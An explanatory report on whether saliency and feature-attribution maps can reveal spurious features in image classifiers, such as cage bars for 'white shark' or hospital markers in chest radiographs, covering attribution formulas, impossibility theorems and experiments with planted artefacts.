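# Whether saliency and feature-attribution maps can detect spurious features without examples of the affected class

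## What is a spurious feature, and what does it mean to look for one without examples?

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures how to sort pictures into classes. It can learn to recognise a class by something irrelevant that often appears with it. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, many pictures in the "white shark" class include parts of the cage that protects the diver with the camera. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a computer to alter pictures of other things, such as a coral reef, until an ImageNet classifier classified them as "white shark". A grid of bars appeared in the reef picture, but no shark did.

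They remarked that the method finds such artefacts "even without images of white-sharks", and called this "an advantage over saliency or feature attribution methods", which mark the parts of a picture that mattered to a classifier's answer. This report examines that claim. The paper makes it in one sentence and reports no experiment with attribution methods on the shark class, so for now it is a plausible argument rather than a finding.

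### How a correlation becomes a feature

To a classifier, a photograph is a long list of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. A neural network passes the list through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer but one holds a set of intermediate numbers, or activations (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a common design). One activation might be high when the picture contains fur and another when it contains parallel bars, although real ones are seldom that tidy. For each class k, the network adds up the activations with a set of weights:

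f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj · φ_j(x) + b_k

Here φ_j(x) is the j-th activation for image x, w_kj is the weight of that activation for class k, and b_k is a constant. The total, f_k(x), is the class's score, or logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_m exp(f_m(x))

Suppose, with invented numbers and only three classes, that a reef photograph gets a logit of 5 for "coral reef" and 2 each for "white shark" and "tiger shark". Softmax gives "coral reef" a probability of 91%. Now suppose bars, but no shark, are added to the picture, and the activation for bars, times its weight for "white shark", adds 5 to that class's logit. The white-shark logit becomes 7 and its probability 88%, while the probability of "coral reef" drops to 12%.

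During training, a program repeatedly compares the classifier's probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct label more probable. If bars appear in white-shark pictures and hardly anywhere else, increasing the weight from bars to "white shark" does this. The label doesn't specify that the classifier should use the animal. A 2024 survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, lists this among the reasons models use such correlations, and adds that training tends to favour cues that are easier to learn or less noisy. Straight bars are presumably easier to learn than a fish seen from any angle in murky water.

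The cue can be uncommon in the training pictures. Boreiko and colleagues found that the same classifier associated watermark text with "granny smith", a class of apples. Of the 1,300 training pictures in that class, 90 (7%) carried a watermark, and 53 (4%) carried one from a single picture agency, iStockphoto.

Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data. The correlation between white sharks and cages is mostly of this second kind, because few white sharks are near a cage at any given moment, but people who photograph them up close are often inside one.

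### The terms

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the label stands for, such as cage bars for the label "white shark". *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines the term similarly and adds that deciding which features qualify takes expertise in the subject. The artefact is the visible or measurable thing in the image that carries the feature, such as the cage, a watermark or a blurred background. The affected class is the class the artefact pushes the classifier towards, here "white shark".

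*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 49 papers and found several competing senses of "spurious", which mostly reflected what developers wanted from their systems. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat.

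A spurious feature in the data may have no effect on the model. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) give the example of the bird feeder, which often appears in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. The feeder matters only if the classifier learns to use it, and they call it "harmful" only when the classifier predicts "hummingbird" from a feeder with no hummingbird present. All four classifiers they tested did this, even for photographs of bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees. Screening all 1,000 classes with one model, they found 322 suspect features in 233 classes.

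Newer kinds of model also have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) measured it in five models that take both images and text. For the great white shark, the most influential other feature in the picture (a boat, the ocean or fish, depending on the model) changed how often the model recognised the animal by 7 to 21 percentage points.

The shark claim contrasts two kinds of explanation. An attribution map is a picture that shows how important each pixel or region of an image is for one output of the model. Saliency maps and heatmaps are kinds of attribution map. For a photograph of a shark behind bars, a map for the output "white shark" might highlight the bars. Whoever makes the map chooses the output. Usually it is the predicted class, the one the model assigns to the image, but it can be a different class, as *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends for some purposes.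 The target class is the class whose score one explains or raises.

A visual counterfactual is a version of an image, changed as little as possible to make the classifier assign it to a chosen target class. An example is the reef picture that the classifier labeled "white shark" after bars were added.

### A case from radiology

The fault that leads a classifier to mistake a cage for a shark could hurt people if it occurred in a medical classifier. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents such a case in detail, using 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images counted as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

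The measure was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A classifier trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on only the Mount Sinai images it scored 0.805, and on only the NIH images 0.733, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital scores 0.861.

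A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, which shows that an artefact can be spread across an image rather than confined to one object.

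Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease. When pneumonia was equally common in the training images from both hospitals, the classifier scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they set the pneumonia rate in the training images to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on images from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the drop is hard to explain unless the classifier was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

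These were research models working on stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on them. But a hospital could adopt such a classifier because of the 0.931 figure and get much worse performance. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that an ordinary test set often contains the same correlation as the training data, so testing on it does not reveal the problem.

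A more extreme result followed within six months. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reported a fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.52, about the level of guessing, when the researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on personal traits and on hospital details such as the scanner. Another group's hip-fracture classifier kept its AUC of 0.99 under a similar test, though that test matched patients on fewer variables.

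This fault still occurs. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) describes a classifier for artery disease that worked well only when sick and healthy people were split between imaging devices in roughly the same way as in the training data.

### What "without examples" can mean

Someone who checks a finished model, an auditor for short, may have very different material to work with. For the white shark, the possibilities are these:

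| What the auditor holds | White-shark example | Is the artefact there to see? |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the affected class that show the artefact | White sharks behind cage bars | Yes, under the label "white shark" |
| Images of the affected class without the artefact | White sharks in open water | No |
| Images of other classes only, some with the artefact | A tiger shark seen from a cage | Yes, but under another label |
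| Images of other classes only, none with the artefact | Coral reefs | No |
| No images at all | The classifier alone | No |

The classifier is the same in every case, and only the auditor's material varies. The classifier was trained on images of caged sharks, so it has a weight connecting bars to "white shark" regardless of what the auditor has.

An auditor can lack the training images because of patient privacy or because a company keeps its data private. Boreiko and colleagues pasted the watermark onto test images and gave them to a more accurate classifier, whose training data also included the JFT-300M collection. The share of its "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 90.3% to 68.3%. This suggests that JFT-300M also contains such watermarks, but the researchers could not check because the collection is not public.

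Under their claim about sharks, the auditor has no pictures of white sharks, caged or not, but may have a picture of a cage. The coral reef example is demanding because it contains no cage. Someone without white-shark pictures might well have one of a tiger shark behind bars or of an empty cage. Such pictures are not scarce. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 classes and, for each, collected 75 real photographs that show the artefact but not the class object, all from a public collection of nine million, although they already knew what they were looking for.

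Adebayo and colleagues instead divide images by whether the artefact is present, whatever the class. Their difficult case is images without the artefact, which includes both white sharks in open water and coral reefs. This difference makes it easy to misapply evidence. An experiment on such images may be weak evidence of how well a method would work for an auditor who lacks the affected class but has a picture of a cage, and success with caged tiger sharks would not show that a method works on reefs.

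### Detecting, identifying and suspecting

Detecting a spurious feature means learning that a model relies on some artefact, while identifying it also requires learning which artefact. The pneumonia classifier's drop to 0.815 in Indiana was evidence of a fault, but that score doesn't indicate that a metal token was involved.

It can be much easier to detect that something is wrong than to identify the feature responsible. Within Mount Sinai, a network classified all 6,254 test images correctly as emergency-department or inpatient. Zech and colleagues learned what distinguished the two groups only when they inspected the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Knowing that something is wrong with the "white shark" class helps someone who wants to repair the training data, but they also need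 to know that the spurious feature is the cage.

It also matters whether the auditor already suspects a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs. If she had suspected the tag, she could have pasted one onto a few images and checked whether the output changed. She could also have drawn attribution maps, which they advise computing for the affected class on images that contain the artefact.

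An auditor who suspects a specific artefact can usually find or make pictures of it, and so obtain some of the missing examples. Without a suspicion, the engineer has to happen to inspect a tagged image and notice that the tag is the problem.

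## What can an attribution map say about a feature that is not in the image?

Suppose an auditor has the classifier and a photograph of a coral reef with no shark or cage in it, and does not suspect any spurious feature. The auditor can compute an attribution map of the photograph for any class, including "white shark". Whether that map can reveal anything about the cage depends mostly on the formula used to compute it.

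### How the main methods compute a map

An attribution method takes an image and a class score and returns one number for each input. Here x_j stands for the j-th input (one colour value of one pixel) and f_k(x) for the score of class k, as before. The simplest method is the input gradient:

∂f_k(x) / ∂x_j

The gradient with respect to an input x_j is the slope of the score as x_j changes. If the slope is 3, raising x_j by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Hesse and colleagues describe a gradient map as a linear approximation of the network, in which each input has a fixed influence on the score. They also note that many methods show only the absolute value of each number, so a pixel that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it.

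Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the input:

x_j · ∂f_k(x) / ∂x_j

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) interpret this as combining how large a feature is with how sensitive the prediction is to it.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise ε_i:

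(1/n) · Σ_i ∂f_k(x + ε_i) / ∂x_j

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, often a black picture. It blends gradually from the baseline to the image, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_k(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_j dt

The numbers in such a map add up to f_k(x) − f_k(x′), a property called completeness. If the image scores 7 for a class and the black picture scores 1, the map divides 6 points among the pixels.

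Occlusion needs no slopes. It covers a region and records how much the score drops:

f_k(x) − f_k(x with region j covered)

SHAP, a relative of occlusion, replaces many combinations of features with values from other data and averages the change that each feature makes. A picture with parts covered is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can change a classifier's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion score can therefore partly measure the effect of the black patch.

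Two other common methods use the network's activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the class score, dividing it at each layer among the activations that contributed to it and keeping the total the same. Grad-CAM uses the activation maps of a late layer, each of which shows roughly where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and usually keeps only the positive part.

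All these methods depend on choices that the finished map doesn't show. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the differences between methods to five such choices, including which output the method explains and which reference it compares the image with. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to those choices, and the reef picture shows why.

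### A reef with no cage in it

A hypothetical classifier has two inputs, s for the amount of shark shape in the picture and c for the amount of cage, each between 0 and 1. The white-shark score is 2s + 3c, and the coral-reef score is always 1. In the reef photograph, s and c are both 0, so the white-shark score is 0 and the classifier labels the picture "coral reef". Adding a complete cage would raise the white-shark score to 3, and the classifier would label the picture "white shark" even though it contains no shark.

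Every method assigns the cage zero attribution in the map for the predicted class, "coral reef", because the score for that class is 1 whatever the picture contains. This is the map most people would start with.

Now suppose the auditor asks for the white-shark map instead. The raw gradient is 2 for the shark shape and 3 for the cage, which shows the fault, since the cage counts for more than the shark. But gradient times input gives the cage 0 × 3 = 0, and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives it (0 − 0) × 3 = 0. Occlusion has no cage to remove, so the score stays the same.

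The raw gradient works in the example because the score rises linearly with c. If we replace 3c with 6·max(0, c − 0.5), the cage adds nothing to the score until c passes one half. Many neural networks are built from units of this kind, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. A complete cage still adds 3 points, but the score is flat at c = 0, so the raw gradient for the cage is now 0 too. The table gives the attribution for the cage in the white-shark score, first for the reef and then for the same reef with a complete cage.

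| Method | No cage, 3c | No cage, threshold | Cage present, 3c | Cage present, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 0.2) | 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 5.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the cage is in the picture, every method gives it a positive value. Even with the threshold, SmoothGrad gives the absent cage a small value, because a few of the noisy copies contain more than half a cage. With noise of 0.5, that value would be 0.95. SmoothGrad can do this only because the noise changes c directly, whereas random noise on the pixels of a real photograph almost never produces a row of bars.

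An attribution map can therefore miss the artefact for three reasons. The coral-reef score doesn't depend on the cage, so no map of that score can show it. A white-shark map that multiplies by what is present can't show the cage when the picture contains none. A map based on the slope shows only how a tiny amount of cage would change the score. Choosing a better class addresses only the first problem, and raises practical problems with real classifiers.

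Hesse and colleagues write that attribution methods highlight only features present in the input "by construction". This is true of methods that multiply by the feature's value or remove the feature. It is also true of Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which give no share of the score to an activation of zero. The raw gradient is an exception when adding even a trace of an absent feature, such as a cage, would change the score.

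Any method that shares three properties with Integrated Gradients gives the same zeros. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods with the first two, which are being complete and being "sensitive", meaning that a feature that never affects the output gets zero. If the score depends on a single feature, such a method must give that feature the score at its present value minus the score at its baseline value. If the method is also linear (the attribution for a sum of two scores is the sum of their attributions), this result applies to the cage term in both versions of the example. The cage is at its baseline value, so its attribution is zero regardless of the term's steepness or threshold.

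If the baseline contained a complete cage, Integrated Gradients would instead give the cage −3 in both versions, correctly indicating that the cage's absence lowers the white-shark score. But an auditor would only know to use that baseline after identifying the artefact.

SHAP offers a partial way around that, since its reference can be a whole collection of pictures. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, when a score is a sum of one-feature terms, the common version of SHAP gives each feature the current value of its term minus that term's average over the collection. If one picture in a hundred shows a complete cage, the absent cage gets −0.03. That value is easy to overlook but isn't zero, and the auditor didn't need to know which pictures had cages. The collection must still contain such pictures, so the method applies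 to the easier case in which the artefact appears under other labels.

### Real pixels

The example makes the gradient look better than it is, because its inputs come with the names "shark shape" and "cage". ResNet-50 usually takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 inputs, and none of them is a cage. If the white-shark score were still 2s + 3c, with the network computing s and c from the pixels, the slope for one pixel value would be:

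∂f/∂x_j = 2 · ∂s/∂x_j + 3 · ∂c/∂x_j

In an image of a reef with no cage, the gradient at each pixel still includes the weight of 3 on the network's cage measure. But that weight is multiplied by how much a slight change in the pixel alters the measure, and the product is added to the pixel's effect on everything else. If the units that respond to bars are below their thresholds throughout the reef, the product is zero. Otherwise, the auditor will at best see a faint pattern showing where the reef would have to get darker or lighter to look more like bars, and somebody would still have to recognise a cage in it.

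Ordinary networks rarely produce anything this readable. According to Günther and colleagues' summary of earlier research on images, their gradients are often noisy and hard to interpret, while those of robust classifiers, which are trained to resist small adversarial changes, are often readable. But adversarial changes also show that an unreadable gradient can still contain information. A standard attack computes the gradient for a class the model did not predict and shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. This can be enough to change an ordinary classifier's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. So the white-shark gradient of a reef can contain accurate information about how to raise the white-shark score, even if a person looking at it would see neither a shark nor a cage.

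The zeros from the other methods also become less clear-cut. A reef photograph differs from a black picture nearly everywhere, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients will put non-zero numbers all over it. By completeness, the numbers from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the white-shark scores of the two pictures. If neither picture contains anything like a cage, the cage term adds nothing to that total, though it could still give individual pixels positive and negative amounts that cancel. Straight coral branches might register as a weak cage, and the map could then mark the branches, but only a very alert auditor would infer a diving cage from that.

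With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can also miss features that are in the image, such as black bars. It always gives pure black pixels zero attribution because they don't differ from the baseline.

### The same probabilities with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to gradients of class scores. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

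f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(g), which cancels. The new network therefore gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image. But its logit gradients are ∇f_k + ∇g, and they can be made arbitrary by the choice of g.

In the two-feature example, let g = −3c. The white-shark score becomes 2s and the coral-reef score becomes 1 − 3c. A complete cage still puts "white shark" 2 points ahead, but the white-shark gradient for the cage has dropped from 3 to 0, and the coral-reef map, which was blank, now gives the cage −3. An auditor would draw opposite conclusions from the two networks' maps about which class score depends on the cage, although both networks give the same answer for every image.

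The obvious repair is to explain something that g cannot change. The difference between the white-shark and coral-reef scores has a slope of 3 for the cage in both networks. The logarithm of the white-shark probability also works:

∇ log p_k = ∇f_k − Σ_m p_m · ∇f_m

For the cage on the reef picture, this comes to about 2.2 in both networks. Even the probability of the predicted class gives some information about the cage. Its slope for the cage is about −0.59, so more cage would make "coral reef" less likely. With a thousand classes, though, that slope combines the effects of all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, and a class with a very low probability contributes almost nothing.

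Several later papers arrive at this kind of contrast. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that explaining one class alone is insufficient, because a feature that supports one class may support others equally. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) agrees that working backwards from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, whose map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between class maps, so a term common to all classes cancels. However, if the method has multiplied a cage's contribution by zero, contrasting classes does not recover it.

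Researchers also disagree on which output works best in practice. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, particularly for Integrated Gradients, but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found instead that methods like Grad-CAM did better on probabilities and methods like Integrated Gradients did better on logits.

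Srinivas and Fleuret show that explaining the logarithm of a probability has its own weaknesses. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and adding a tiny, rapid ripple to it barely changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. When the classifier is very confident, the gradient of the loss for the class it favours is close to zero, so noise can outweigh it.

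Their argument shows that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but they also remark that those of ordinary networks are surprisingly well structured. The way networks are trained may partly explain this. For each training picture, the softmax loss pushes the logits of the different classes by amounts that add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes, which starts out small, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it further. A large cage term shared by every class is more likely in a network that someone has altered than in one trained the usual way. This does not rule out terms shared by only some classes. For example, blue water could raise the scores of all the shark classes and appear in each of their maps without helping the classifier tell one shark from another.

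Their explanation for the structure is that a logit behaves like a rough measure of how typical a picture is of photographs in that class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by training networks to fit that measure to the data better or worse. They then altered random inputs to raise a class's logit and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the result:

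| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Altered inputs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Trained for a worse fit | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Trained for a better fit | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Trained with a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Networks of similar accuracy thus had gradients of very different quality, and the gradient maps looked clearer for the last two. If the explanation is right, an auditor also faces the opposite risk. A white-shark gradient might contain bars even if the classifier hardly used them to decide, because cages are typical of white-shark photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. If logit gradients are used anyway, they recommend limiting them to networks trained like the last two.

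*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) examined the link between maps and predictions across 30,000 networks with different training settings. Maps from gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM were only weakly related to the predictions, and the relationship was even weaker in the best-performing networks. Each network had only 4,970 parameters, so the result may not carry over to an ImageNet classifier.

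### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known theoretical result against attribution. It proves that if the range of possible models is moderately rich, any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Neural networks easily meet that condition.

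In a second cage example, the picture contains a whole cage and the baseline contains none. With one classifier, the white-shark score rises steadily from 0 to 3 as the cage is added. With another, it rises to 4 at half a cage and then falls back to 3. A complete method gives the cage 3 points in both cases, because the total depends only on the scores with no cage and with the whole cage. But removing a small part of the cage would lower the first classifier's score and raise the second's, and nobody can tell from the attribution alone which will happen.

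The theorem proves that misleading models exist. It does not show how often training produces them, although the methods also performed near chance in the paper's image experiments. The theorem concerns using attribution values to infer how a model responds to changes, which is more demanding than noticing a highlighted cage and then testing it.

The theorem also doesn't cover the reef, because it assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and the reef has exactly the baseline amount of cage. The attribution there is zero for the simpler reason that Taimeskhanov and Garreau give. The raw gradient isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and it gives the local slope correctly, though a local slope is of limited use.

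Later work has mostly extended the result. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. They had to choose the function's values carefully, but the example shows that blank maps for a feature throughout a dataset don't guarantee that the model ignores it. A theorem with a similar name, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is about ranking features that occur together. When two such features had equal effects, their order flipped about half the time. That might matter for a photograph of a shark behind bars, but it hardly matters for a photograph of a reef that contains neither feature.

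Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation rules out any of the ways a model might label other inputs, once its output for one input is known. Gradients rule out none if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a limit on how steep it gets, because one can change the slope at a single point and leave the function the same almost everywhere else. Any finite number of maps has the same problem. Gradients do rule out some possibilities if the slope can change only slowly, which fits the observation that robust classifiers have more readable gradients. The proofs are for tabular data, and the researchers leave images to future work. They also say that explanations can still be useful heuristics for debugging, which is much like an auditor's search for a first suspicion.

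Their results don't favour counterfactuals in general, since a counterfactual is informative about an arbitrary continuous function only if it is provably the nearest input with a different label, and practical search methods can't guarantee that. Without that guarantee, it shows only how the model labels that one input. For the shark cage, one input may be enough to start with, because a reef with bars and no shark that the classifier labels "white shark" is already an example of the fault.

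## Do attribution maps pick out an artefact that is in the image?

In the two-feature example, every method gave the cage a positive value when it was in the picture. An auditor who has photographs of caged white sharks is in this easier position. In one famous case, researchers found a real fault through a heatmap of such a photograph.

### The horse and the watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two classifiers trained on such photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. They recognised horses about equally well, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100 on the collection's usual measure.

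Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that a neural network and a Fisher vector model classified images in very different ways. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmap was concentrated in the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had similar tags, which were distinctive of that class.

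When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer classified the photograph as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that a very attentive person could have noticed the tag in the photographs, but apparently nobody had.

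The editing proved that the model relied on the tag, after the heatmap had led someone to look at the corner. This counts less in the heatmap's favour if it would also have marked the corner for a model that ignored the tag. The network did ignore the tag, and its heatmap left the corner blank, which is encouraging, but this is a single comparison between two very different kinds of model.

### Tests with planted artefacts

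In a controlled test, researchers put the artefact into the training data themselves, so they know what a correct map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it could answer from the background alone.

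The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and was close to 0 for random noise. The first version puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second version weights the background by the map that the same method produces when the animal is missing. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this version, and the researchers concluded that the methods do identify the background.

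That conclusion seems too favourable. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a picture, scored 0.98 on one version and 0.075 on the other. The version with the high scores is also built partly from the method's own output, so a method can score well on it by being consistent, even if it is wrong.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on the same birds and dogs could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so we can't be sure that a correct map should mark only the background.

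Their own test avoids this by making the original contents of the picture useless for predicting its label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, took two species at a time, and reassigned the two labels at random. They then chose one of the labels and added an artefact to every picture that had it. The artefact was a watermark, blurring, a change of brightness, a shift in hue or random pixel noise. Since nothing else predicted the label, a classifier that gets more than 95% of new pictures right must be using the artefact. Of the 100 classifiers they trained, 70 passed that threshold.

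For those classifiers, a correct map should place nearly all its importance inside the area that the artefact can alter. They tried the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides different combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. None of the five consistently came close to this. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in areas that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there.

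The details are not reassuring either:

- SHAP gave more importance to watermarks in a larger font, although a classifier that passes the accuracy test relies on a small watermark just as much. An auditor needs most help with the artefacts that are hard to see.
- As a classifier improves during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the map should grow. It grew clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but only slightly or erratically for the other combinations.
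- Maps often marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a missing watermark was the only evidence for the other label.

In another experiment, the researchers kept each original label with probability r, so the birds became informative again as r rose from 0.5 to 1. SHAP approximates Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit between contributors. For a nearly perfect classifier, the artefact's Shapley share must be at least 1.5 − r, or 90% when r is 0.6. The share SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but the shares for the other artefacts showed no such trend.

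Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before any real audit. The auditor trains a classifier that is certain to use a known artefact, then checks whether the method highlights it. This is sensible, although success with a watermark would be little evidence that the method can detect a slight blur.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested more methods on a larger classifier. They planted trojans, which are deliberate associations between a trigger in the picture and an unrelated class. For example, pasting a smiley emoji into a photograph made an ImageNet classifier classify it as a bullfrog 96% of the time. They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 pictures containing such patches and measured how closely each map matched the patch's location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks abrupt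 changes in brightness without using the classifier.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. These results are poor, given that the trigger is a bright, compact object that fills about 8% of the frame.

Occlusion is well suited to the patches, because covering one removes the whole trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. It would probably fail on the pneumonia classifier's hospital cues, which were spread so widely that covering one region would leave many others.

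### A watermark that the classifier does not use

The edge detector's good results suggest that maps may depend more on the picture than on the classifier. One way to test this is to compute maps of the same watermarked photograph for networks that learned to use the watermark and for networks that did not. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this test on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a light, translucent logo with some text, covering about 12% of the pixels, to different shares of the training pictures.

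In the "confounded" setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the "balanced" setting, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. In the third setting, no picture had the watermark. They trained 25 networks in each setting and tested each network on all three kinds of picture. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training setting and test pictures.

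| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The drop from 0.923 to 0.790 shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. The balanced networks scored about the same in every test, so the watermark hardly affected their accuracy.

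The researchers then computed maps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They used five methods at their default settings: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and Deconvolution, which works backwards through the network with a modified gradient rule. They took the absolute value of every number in the map and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

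RIW = (average importance of a pixel in the watermark) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole picture)

An RIW of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. If maps reflect what a network has learned, the RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. These are the averages for pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
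|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (ignores the network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

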